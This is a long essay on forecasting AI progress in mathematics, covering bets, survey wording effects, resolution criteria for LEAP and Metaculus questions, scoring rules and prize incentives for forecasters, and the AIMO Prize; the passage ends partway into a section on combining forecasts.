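Litt added that the ability had to be repeatable, so one lucky counterexample would not be enough, but that an autonomous proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis should count by itself. He also said that, as judge, he would lean towards Besiroglu if the result was unclear. This was generous, since Litt had $750 at stake, and it probably made the bet somewhat easier for Besiroglu to win than its written terms suggest.

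Some traders thought the terms implied too much to be believable. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so one trader calculated that, under those terms, AI could match its yearly output for $4 million. A hundred times that output, which the trader judged to be worth more than a year of all human mathematics, would cost $400 million, which AI companies could easily afford. Another trader distinguished between two outcomes that the first had treated as one. He gave a probability of more than 70% to AI becoming competitive with mathematicians by 2030, but less than 35% to AI becoming better than them across the board.

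In July 2025, after the Olympiad results, Litt wrote that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. His estimate was still about 25%, perhaps a little higher, when he later spoke to Epoch AI. In that interview he predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously in the next ten years. He gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved by anyone in that time.

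His main reason was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. They also couldn't learn about a new mathematical object by playing with it, as a researcher does. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort suggests that a company can get around the first obstacle by running many agents in parallel. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of work in total, though no single agent worked for more than four days.

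Litt changed his mind before AI solved any of the famous problems. "I now expect to lose this bet," he wrote in February 2026, in an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He thought he had misjudged even the existing models. Manifold traders were not much more confident than he was, with the price at 63% in April.

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of AI results that each solved, or made substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. Litt, who would have judged the outcome, conceded within days, three and a half years early. His concession was another forecast, because he said that no AI had yet met the terms but expected one to do so very soon.

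He told Be Giant that he had made two mistakes. He had underestimated how fast AI would progress, and he had assumed that it would do mathematics more or less as people do, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models of August 2026 still lacked many of a mathematician's skills and did high-quality work in only a small part of the subject. But they knew so much, and so far surpassed people in some other ways, that they could often do without the missing skills.

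## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

Changes in wording have moved AI researchers' forecasts by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey (ESPAI), the median date for machines outperforming people at everything was 2047 when the organisers asked about tasks and 2116 when they asked about occupations. For questions about mathematics, the resolution criteria can matter as much as the phrasing. On the most natural reading of LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, a proof that AI found in September 2026 can't count as a solution by the end of 2027.

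### The survey experiments

The ESPAI organisers expected wording to affect the answers, so they gave different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, a large gap between their answers must come from the questions.

In one experiment, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of the milestone happening within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions, but in 2023 the 50% date for AI outperforming humans at every task was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

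Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in earlier rounds. They don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Their median of 2047, then 24 years away, therefore combines the answers of two groups whose expected waits differed by a factor of two.

The organisers also asked about the mathematical tasks in both forms, but the medians they report for those tasks combine the two sets of answers. The figures of 17 and 34 years come from the general question, so they don't show how large the effect was for mathematics. If it was proportionally the same, the 27-year median for solving a famous open problem would split into about 19 and 38 years, or 2042 and 2061. Even the earlier date would have been 16 years too late, so the question's format probably doesn't fully explain the error.

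The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations is harder to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every job. Yet in all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, the median date for automating all occupations was more than 60 years later than the one for tasks. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

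The two versions differed by more than one word. Before giving their final answer, respondents who got the occupations version predicted when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their final answer later. Only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people given the occupations version predicted when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

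The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last fit their late dates for theorem proving. The largest group of answers (91) fell under "Computer and Mathematical" occupations, ahead of the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). That category also includes programmers and computer scientists, so it's unclear how many respondents meant mathematicians.

The organisers also estimated the timing indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance while they had worked in it and assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. The median result was 19 years. A headline about the 2023 survey could therefore give 19, 24 or 93 years, depending on the question.

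### Two years after publication

ESPAI's respondents had to consider only what AI would be able to do, while LEAP's panel members also had to forecast whether the Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) would report a solution. The full text of LEAP's Millennium question, given in the paper by Murphy and colleagues, requires "credible reports by CMI that a solution has been found" for a "yes".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022, text dating from 2018) requires a solution to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. The institute judges acceptance by such things as articles, conferences and awards. If it thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the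 area. The committee reports "within a reasonable time", so the rules set no fixed deadline.

A solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof more than eight months after that deadline, and checking it in Lean doesn't shorten the two-year wait after publication.

To meet the 2030 deadline, a solution must be in print by the end of 2028. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 thought there was a 60% chance of a proof being published by then, and a 70% chance that the Clay Institute would recognise such a proof by the end of 2030. Their forecast should be 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%. The same person could believe there was an 85% chance that AI would find a proof before 2031, because that figure includes proofs published in 2029 or 2030, which would be too late to count towards the 42%.

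A forecast on this question therefore doesn't reliably show what the forecaster thinks AI can do. A panel member who gave 20%, the median for 2030, might have seen a 25% chance of a published proof and an 80% chance that, if published, it would be recognized. Another might have put the proof at 80% and recognition at 25%. Both would have forecast 20% despite disagreeing widely about what AI could do.

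A 70% chance of recognition may be generous. The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded the prize only for the Poincaré conjecture, about seven years after publication, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. With a similar delay, a Navier–Stokes paper published in 2027 would not win the prize until 2034. The Clay institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, defends an "unhurried" evaluation and predicts that humans will find the Riemann proof arduous to understand. However, the institute can relax its journal requirements if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and it can change its rules at any time.

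### Has the Clay Institute already reported a solution?

LEAP's wording allows a much earlier "yes". The criteria mention a credible report that someone has found a solution, but not a prize or the end of the Clay Mathematics Institute's evaluation. Three days after OpenAI published its proof, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. A lenient judge could call that a credible report.

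The stricter reading is better, because "apparently" does not confirm the result and the announcement refers readers to the prize rules for the evaluation. Mayland, a co-author of the LEAP paper, also read the question this way. Still, the choice of reading would greatly change the 2027 scores. The median expert forecast of 10% would get a Brier score of 0.01 if the question resolved to "no" and 0.81 if "yes". Mayland's forecast of 2% would score 0.0004 or 0.96.

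The Clay Mathematics Institute could also accept a solution without paying the million-dollar prize. Under its rules, it may decide to make no award if it can't determine who deserves the credit, which is a real possibility for Navier–Stokes. LEAP's question should still resolve to "yes" in that case, so a panel member who thought it was about the award would have forecast too low a probability.

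### What counts as substantial help

If mathematicians say they had substantial help from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute will ask five experts in the problem's field whether the AI-assisted part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". At least three must agree. A majority vote gives some protection against one eccentric judge. If each expert independently had a 60% chance of agreeing, a majority would agree 68% of the time. But specialists in the same field tend to share opinions, so five may not be much more reliable than one.

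The vote could be difficult even when everyone knows what happened. In the Navier–Stokes work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, language models helped explore an approach that other mathematicians had suggested, so an expert might consider the models' contribution important but not original. For the Riemann hypothesis, it's hard to imagine people writing 17 million lines of Lean by hand, but mathematicians don't yet understand the proof well enough to judge originality.

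The last part of the test also lacks a time limit. One expert could say that a proof didn't need AI because people would have found it by 2100, while another might ask only whether people would have found it that decade. Mayland called "substantially assisting" highly subjective and allowed that the judges might be more liberal than he was.

The Metaculus question describes a different event because it requires independent AI work and a peer-reviewed paper. Metaculus also accepts a proof that the problem is undecidable, meaning that the statement can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms.

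| | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| AI's role | Solves the problem or substantially assists | Solves it independently |
| Who must accept the result | Clay Mathematics Institute | A peer-reviewed mathematics journal |
| Earliest "yes" for a paper published in June 2027 | June 2029 | June 2027 |

Metaculus's question has stricter terms about AI's role than LEAP's, but it can resolve much sooner once a paper is out. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could settle the Metaculus question two years before LEAP's. The Riemann proof could satisfy LEAP's experts but not Metaculus's terms, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude. A difference between the two groups' forecasts therefore doesn't show which group expected faster progress in AI.

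### The FrontierMath question that Metaculus annulled

Changes to a benchmark can invalidate a question that was clear when forecasters answered it. In Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, 143 people forecast the best results before September 2026. Metaculus resolved the questions about three other benchmarks but annulled the one about FrontierMath Tier 4, so forecasts on it received no score.

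Metaculus gives no reason for the result, but the repairs to the benchmark are the most likely one. Forecasters seem to have predicted the number of problems solved, and the June 2026 version, documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), cut the unpublished set from 48 problems to 41. A forecast of 24 solved problems would therefore mean a score of 50% on the old set but 59% on the new one. The corrections also made some previously unsolvable problems solvable.

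The question writers had some warning that this could happen, because Epoch AI had identified issues with two Tier 4 problems in January. Annulling the question was probably fairer than choosing a version afterward, but it denied credit to people who had foreseen rapid progress on Tier 4.

Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* counts an updated version of the benchmark if it has "comparable difficulty". At one point the price implied a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on version 2. Whether version 2 is comparably difficult is debatable. The remaining problems may be as hard as before, but removing the impossible ones makes a high score easier to get.

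The creator of another Manifold market, on whether AI would exceed 80%, chose the opposite rule, that only the original FrontierMath counts even if Epoch AI adds tiers or problems. The rule doesn't cover corrections to existing problems. If corrected versions don't count, errors in the originals may have made "yes" impossible, as on Metaculus's 85% question.

People can disagree about whose measurement counts even when the benchmark stays the same. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, one trader wanted to accept OpenAI's own figure of 32%, because an earlier market had resolved on it and Epoch AI's testing software might be worse than OpenAI's. Another saw no reason to take companies' internal numbers seriously. Both positions are defensible, so the question's author should choose between them before trading starts.

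### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panel members would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. When the first results came out in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the question had not asked for that probability.

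The probability of a scenario is different from the share of a panel expected to say it happened. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows this with a hypothetical panel of 57 people. With slightly simplified numbers, suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 people to choose "rapid" if it happens and 11 to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average number of votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11, or about 20, which is 35% of the panel. LEAP's scoring penalises the squared error, so 35% is the best answer. If it penalised the absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median outcome of 11 votes, or 19%.

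On the same assumptions about the panel, a forecaster who expected 23% of the votes to go to "rapid" would give rapid progress only about a 6% chance. A published figure of 23% could therefore overstate that person's belief about fourfold.

Probably few panel members did this arithmetic. The question and its descriptions filled more than three pages, and one superforecaster admitted that he had answered as if the organisers wanted a probability. Mayland has said that when a question is badly defined, 100 people can end up forecasting 100 different things. The average here may mix several interpretations that can't be separated now.

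The organisers corrected the paper and their announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". They had reasonably asked for forecasts of the panel's votes because votes can be counted in 2030, whereas a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively. Co-author Ezra Karger said the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence.

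Titotal accepts the case for scoring but thinks one number can't show both what an expert expects from AI and how they expect the panel to vote. An expert who predicts a 50% vote share might be unsure about AI but expect a unanimous panel, or be sure about AI but expect the panel to vote at random. Titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of rapid progress and adding a separate question about the votes. This would make the survey a few minutes longer, but that seems worthwhile to learn what the experts meant.

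Votes in 2030 may also be hard to interpret because each scenario combines many abilities. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days, which fairly describes the Navier–Stokes proof. But the scenario also includes prize-winning novels and robots that can fix plumbing. A panel member who sees superhuman mathematics and clumsy robots will have to decide how much each should count.

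### Writing a better question

Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems would make a good basis for a question about research mathematics, because it settles in advance most of what announcements of AI proofs leave unclear. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites Terence Tao's complaints that companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose the cost, and leave it unclear how much people helped or how much of the solution was already in the literature. The benchmark uses problems chosen from a list of 652, gives every AI system $300 per problem and allows no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems tested solved none.

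A forecasting question could be whether any publicly available model will score at least 25% in a run that Epoch AI completes before 1 January 2028. The words "publicly available" matter because that condition alone caused some IMO markets to resolve the opposite way from others. The terms should state that Lean determines whether each proof is valid and that Epoch AI decides whether the run followed the rules. They should also apply the deadline to the end of the run, not to the date of a company's announcement.

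The author would still need a rule for changes to the list. If a Lean statement turns out not to match the problem Erdős posed, or if someone publishes a solution before the run, Epoch AI could remove that problem and apply the 25% threshold to the rest. Removing eight problems would lower the number of solutions required from 17 to 15.

The budget deserves as much thought as the deadline. At $300 each, the 68 problems cost at most $20,400 in total, while Aaronson estimated that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort cost at least $15 million. A "no" on this question could therefore mean that AI could not solve the problems, or only that nobody had paid for enough computing.

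## Do prizes make forecasts more accurate?

Even a carefully worded question gets misleading answers if forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs. Paying everyone by a proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but many contests pay only the top-ranked forecasters, which rewards exaggeration. Some evidence suggests that people forecast better when they expect to be scored. None of the main studies isolates the effect of prizes on the accuracy of forecasts about mathematics.

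### Paying everyone or paying the winner

Suppose an organiser pays each forecaster $100 × (1 − Brier score). Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a Brier score of 0.0900 from reporting 10% and 0.0925 from reporting 5%. The expected payments are $91.00 and $90.75, so reporting 5% lowers the expected payment by 25 cents. Reporting 10% gives the highest expected payment of any possible report.

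By the same arithmetic, such a payment does little to reward research. If the forecaster spends a day on the question and learns that the chance is 20%, changing the report from 10% to 20% raises the expected payment by only $1.

Suppose that ten people all believe 10%, and the organiser offers a single prize of $1,000 for the best score, split equally if there is a tie. If all ten report 10%, each gets $100. But if nine report 10% and the tenth reports 5%, the tenth has the best score (0.0025 against 0.0100) whenever the event doesn't happen, and so wins the whole prize 90% of the time.

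| Tenth person's report | Expected Brier score | Expected payment if everyone is paid by score | Expected payment if only the winner is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0900 | $91.00 | $100 |
| 5% | 0.0925 | $90.75 | $900 |

The other nine can work this out too. Each wants to report slightly less than the lowest of the others, so the reports fall until all ten are 0%, even though everyone believes the chance is 10%. Nobody then gains by reporting a higher number, because it would win only if the event happens. A 10% chance of $1,000 is worth $100, the same as the tenth of the prize each forecaster gets by staying at 0%.

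Real forecasters rarely know one another's beliefs this well, but they face the same temptation. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care partly about a proper score and partly about beating a rival. They found that these forecasters should typically exaggerate by moving their reported probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A bonus for first place can therefore distort forecasts even if everyone also earns money for accuracy.

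Some contestants openly design their forecasts to win rather than to be as accurate as possible. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. Landgraf modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was sensible for him, but the organisers did not necessarily get his most accurate forecasts, and he could have put the effort of modelling his rivals into predicting the games.

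Organisers have practical reasons to keep paying only the winners. A million-dollar prize attracts more publicity than a thousand small payments would, and making one payment is cheaper and legally simpler than making many.

A prize for the winner would lower the probabilities that forecasters report for an event most people think unlikely, such as an AI winning IMO gold by 2025. Forecasters did err in that direction. The prizes may not be the cause, though, because the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys had no accuracy prize to win and still gave dates for mathematics that were decades too late.

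### Luck at the top of the ranking

First place is an unreliable sign of skill even when everyone reports honestly. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 entrants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The best entrant knew every probability exactly, and the worst was off by about 30 percentage points, too high or too low at random. In one-to-one comparisons, an entrant with typical errors of 10 points beat one with errors of 15 points 78% of the time. But the most likely winner of the whole contest ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best entrants never won.

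The best entrants submit nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate entrants do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and in a large field a few will happen to err toward the actual outcomes. Aldous gives a case in which every event has a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster's squared errors over 100 questions always add up to 25. Someone who reports 40% or 60% at random averages 26, but still has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Among hundreds of such people, at least one will almost certainly beat the perfect forecaster.

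The paradox is strongest when some entrants are close to perfect. When Aldous gave even the best entrants substantial errors, they became the most likely winners, though by less than one might expect. He also assumed that entrants' errors were independent, but conceded that people who share the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Most forecasters erred in the same direction on AI and mathematics. Whoever predicted the fastest progress would probably win a contest on those questions, and the result couldn't show whether that person had good reasons or was simply an optimist.

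### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest's rules always pick the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, honest forecasting can't always be strictly the best strategy. They instead give each forecaster a chance of winning that depends on accuracy, then draw the winner at random. They adapted the idea from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), in which each forecaster's payment depends on how far their score is above or below the average of the others.

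For a single question with *n* forecasters, the procedure has three steps:

1. Give each person a score of 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. Set each person's chance of winning at 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).
3. Draw one winner using those chances, which always add up to 100%.

In the ten-forecaster example, everyone has a 10% chance if all report honestly. If the tenth reports 5%, that forecaster's chance rises to 10.075% when the event doesn't happen and falls to 9.075% when it does. The chance averages 9.975%, so exaggerating now slightly lowers it. Forecasters can't improve their chances by changing anyone else's score, so their best strategy is to maximise their own expected score by reporting what they believe.

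The lottery encourages honest forecasts but hardly favours skill. With *n* forecasters and one question, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster among ten has at most a 20% chance. To improve on this, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are unrelated, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

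That can take a very large number of questions. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues note in *WOMAC* (2025) that the number required for the lottery grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of entrants, compared with log *n* for an ordinary contest with honest entrants. Going from 10 entrants to 1,000 would triple the number of questions in the ordinary contest but multiply it by 300 in the lottery. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proposes a lottery that favours high total scores much more strongly. It needs far fewer questions, but guarantees only that forecasters will report something close to their beliefs.

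Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used either lottery, and think one important reason is that organisers don't want to choose winners at random. They propose scoring people against the best combination of the other entrants' forecasts instead of against what happened. Someone who gave a 6% chance to an event with a true chance of 5% would then no longer score badly just because it happened. In tests on past forecasting data, their method predicted people's later accuracy better than ordinary scoring did.

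It looks less suitable for AI milestones. If nearly everyone gives AI less than a 10% chance of winning IMO gold, even the best combination of their forecasts may be too low, and a lone entrant who said 50% for good reasons would score badly despite being right.

### More questions, and questions that move together

Adding questions weakens the motive to exaggerate, provided the questions are unrelated. Suppose each of many events has a 10% chance of happening. If nine of the ten forecasters report 10% for every event and the tenth reports 5%, the tenth gets the best total score only if fewer than 7.5% of the events happen.

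| Questions | Chance that reporting 5% wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 100 unrelated | 21% |
| 1,000 unrelated | Less than 1% |
| 100 that all resolve the same way | 90% |

An honest report still earns a tenth of the prize on average, so reporting 5% is more profitable than honesty with 100 unrelated questions but not with 1,000. A smaller exaggeration does better. With 100 questions, a forecaster who reports 9% wins 45% of the time, because the nine honest forecasters are tied and any small difference separates the tenth from them. Adding questions mainly reduces how much a forecaster can profitably exaggerate.

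Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honest forecasts don't always give the best chance of winning, however many questions there are. This contradicts a common belief, repeated by Aldous, that honesty is best in the long run. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rivals, who know nothing, report 50% for everything. If the expert believes 90%, reporting 70% gives a better chance of winning than reporting 90%, because the expert is far enough ahead to give up some expected accuracy for a steadier score.

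They also found that two contestants will be nearly honest if they are about equally good and each is quite unsure what the other will report. In a larger group, each person has to beat the best of all the others, so exaggerating becomes attractive again. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most to gain from misreporting.

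Questions about AI rarely meet the condition of being unrelated. If 100 questions always resolve the same way, the contest is no better than one with a single question, as the last row of the table shows. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) studies less extreme cases. For the steeper kind of lottery, the number of questions required by its guarantee of a good winner grows with the square of the number of others each question is closely tied to. If each question is closely tied to ten others instead of one, the guarantee requires 100 times as many questions.

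One of their examples fits AI milestones well. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, giving every milestone on a list a 75% chance, or slow, giving each a 25% chance. An honest forecaster reports 50% throughout and scores 0.25 on every question, where lower is better. People who reported 75% throughout average about 0.19 if progress is fast, as do people who reported 25% throughout if it is slow. With enough questions, the honest forecaster always loses to one of these groups. Yet before anyone knows the pace, both groups expect an average score of about 0.31, which is worse than the honest forecaster's 0.25. A contestant who wants to win therefore has a reason to pick one pace and make every forecast fit it.

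### When the answer is years away

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can still expect to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs when payment is delayed, but the delay weakens their motive to work on the forecast. A person choosing between an hour of paid work today and a slightly better chance of a prize in 2030 may reasonably choose the paid work.

In prediction markets, a long wait for the payout can also affect prices. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an AI finds a certain proof within four years costs 5 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is only 1%. Betting against the proof costs 95 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of about 1% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on stakes, the trader may do better with a savings account, so the price can stay at 5 cents even if well-informed people think it is too high. For the same reason, the price of a contract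 on an almost certain event can stay too low. Very high and very low prices on distant milestones are therefore less informative than those near the middle.

Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay forecasters within weeks, even on a question about 2100. As Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains it, the organiser sets up several teams and rewards each for predicting the others' answers. If every team expects the others to aim for the most accurate answer, that answer is also its best guess of what they will say.

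*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment testing the method. People who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group accountable to neither standard. This is good evidence that people forecast more accurately when they expect to be scored, even if the score doesn't depend on the outcome itself.

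Reciprocal scoring is riskier when most forecasters share a mistake. In mid-2025 LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by the end of 2030. A panel member who expected 94% by September 2026 would have been right, but would have earned more under reciprocal scoring by submitting something near 75%. The organiser would not have learned that the member disagreed. The XPT asked people separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of others' forecasts, which at least keeps both on record.

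In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this kind of measure as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which seems right. The measure can favour one side of a debate. In the XPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. That could mean good judges worry less, or that people who know the prevailing opinion tend to share it. The organisers can't tell which until enough of the long-range questions resolve.

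### How the main exercises pay

Few of the exercises that asked about mathematics use a pure winner's prize.

| Exercise | What earns money |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | $50 for replying, whatever the answers |
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | Accuracy, from a pool of $5,000 per benchmark |
| XPT, 2022 | Accuracy, persuasive reasons and predicting other participants' forecasts |
| LEAP | A flat fee per survey, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written reasons |
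| Metaculus tournaments | Accuracy, with high totals rewarded more than proportionally |

Hypermind usually pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule. Between 60 and 70 people entered the contest that included the MATH benchmark, so the average payout per person was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 for each of the four dates. Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the contest, later wondered whether this was too little to make people try hard.

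LEAP's flat fee is roughly $230 per hour of recorded survey time for the median expert, regardless of accuracy. For the accuracy prizes, Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for probabilities and a different proper scoring rule for quantiles. Under that rule, a 25th percentile that is too high is penalized three times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, and the reverse holds for a 75th percentile. They adjust the scores for each question's difficulty, and answering an extra question can never reduce someone's chance of a prize. They acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage extreme forecasts, even when the scoring rules are proper.

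Metaculus usually divides a tournament's pool in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and people with negative totals get nothing. This spreads the money more widely than a single prize but still rewards some risk-taking. For example, a forecaster who is sure to score 10 gets 100 shares of the pool, while one with an even chance of scoring 0 or 18 averages only 9 points but 162 shares. Most Metaculus questions offer no prize money, so their forecasters compete for points and reputation.

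Payment also affects who stays to the end. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one XPT participant said they continued when the tournament felt like a drag because of the money, their commitment to finish and their wish for there to be more forecasting. Another took part less than planned because it took so much effort. A prize might therefore improve a group's forecasts by keeping busy experts involved, even if it made no individual more accurate.

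### What the evidence shows

The most relevant experiment, by Karger and colleagues, compared ways of holding people accountable, which isn't quite the same as comparing a prize with no prize. AI Impacts' randomized test of payment in 2023 measured only response rates.

Studies comparing real-money and play-money markets give mixed results. Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (2004) compared one exchange of each kind on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found real-money prices more accurate for events outside sport. Neither study assigned traders to the exchanges at random, and football games resolve within days, so tied-up money is hardly a problem. The prices for IMO gold aren't directly comparable either, because the real-money contracts had much narrower terms than Manifold's.

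The largest set of paid forecasts about AI comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. He used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range earns zero. About 70% of the combined forecasts scored above zero, and their average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions that asked for a number.

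This was a poor result for a tournament with prize money, but it doesn't show whether the prizes helped or hurt, because no unpaid group answered the same questions. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that they attracted less or weaker effort. Forecasts in an earlier series of AI questions on Metaculus had scored better, averaging 1.766, but only 11 of the numerical questions had resolved, and the forecasters were a selected mix of top performers and AI safety experts.

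The errors followed a pattern that also appears in forecasts about mathematics. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, so the tournament's forecasts looked unbiased overall. Accuracy didn't clearly fall as the wait for an answer grew from under a year to about two years. This is weak evidence that delaying rewards doesn't make forecasts less accurate, but two years is short compared with the wait for answers to LEAP's questions about 2040.

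Steinhardt paid the Samotsvety group far more per person than Hypermind's entrants could expect, but the group also underestimated the chance of rapid progress on the MATH benchmark. This is only one group and one benchmark. Still, if the main problem was that nobody knew how fast AI would improve, paying the same forecasters more would probably have lengthened their explanations without making their forecasts more accurate.

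A good test of whether prizes improve accuracy would be fairly cheap. An organiser could give several hundred people the same forecasting questions about mathematics, pay half of them a flat fee and the other half by a proper scoring rule with the same average payment, and compare the two groups' scores. The questions would have to cover more than one year and more than one kind of mathematics, or a single surprise could decide the result.

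### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

A solution prize pays people to bring about the event that others are forecasting. XTX Markets announced the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in November 2023 with a fund of $10 million. Half is the grand prize for an open model that reaches gold-medal standard in a contest the organisers have approved. The rest is for smaller progress prizes.

The progress contests run on Kaggle and are much easier to grade than the Olympiad, because each answer is a whole number rather than a proof. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access, so teams can't pass the problems to a company's private model. Winners must publish their work so that others can reproduce it. A team called Numina won the first contest in 2024 with 29 correct answers out of 50. A team from the chip maker Nvidia won the second in 2025 with 34 out of 50, on harder problems.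 The organisers opened a third contest in November 2025, when the grand prize was still unclaimed.

A prize for mathematical AI can bring forward the date that forecasters are trying to predict. Someone who estimated in early 2023 when an open-source model would win IMO gold could not have known that XTX Markets would soon announce $10 million in prizes for open mathematical AI. Even a sensible forecast might have become out of date after that announcement. To allow for this, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a new prize as well as the difficulty of the mathematics.

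Prizes should speed up small teams the most. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for much of a university group's work on an open model, but it matters little to a company that can spend $15 million on computing for one problem. The AIMO Prize has therefore probably done more to speed up the arrival of the first open model with a gold-medal score than that of the first AI of any kind with such a score.

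A solution prize also affects when results appear. Teams have a reason to hold back their best work until a contest opens and publish it when the contest ends, so a capability may exist for months before the public sees it. When a market resolves on the prize itself, as Kalshi's and Polymarket's did, the contest calendar can matter as much as progress in AI. If no approved contest is due before the market closes, "no" is a good bet even for a trader who is sure a good enough model exists.

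People who can influence the outcome may also bet on it. A team that expects to win the grand prize could buy "yes" contracts before it enters, which would at least move the price in the right direction. A team with a winning model would have little reason to bet on "no" and withhold the model with $5 million at stake, since the whole Polymarket contract attracted only about $1 million in trading. If the prize were small and the market large, a team could earn more by betting on "no" and leaving the problem unsolved.

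## How should many forecasts be combined into one?

Organisers who collect many forecasts usually publish a single combined one. AI Impacts averages its respondents' probabilities, LEAP reports the median expert forecast, and Metaculus displays a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. These and other methods can give results that differ by a factor of three on the same set of answers.

### Four formulas and one example

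Suppose *n* people give the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ. The mean is their sum divided by *n*:

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The median is the middle value once the forecasts are in order, or halfway between the middle two if *n* is even.

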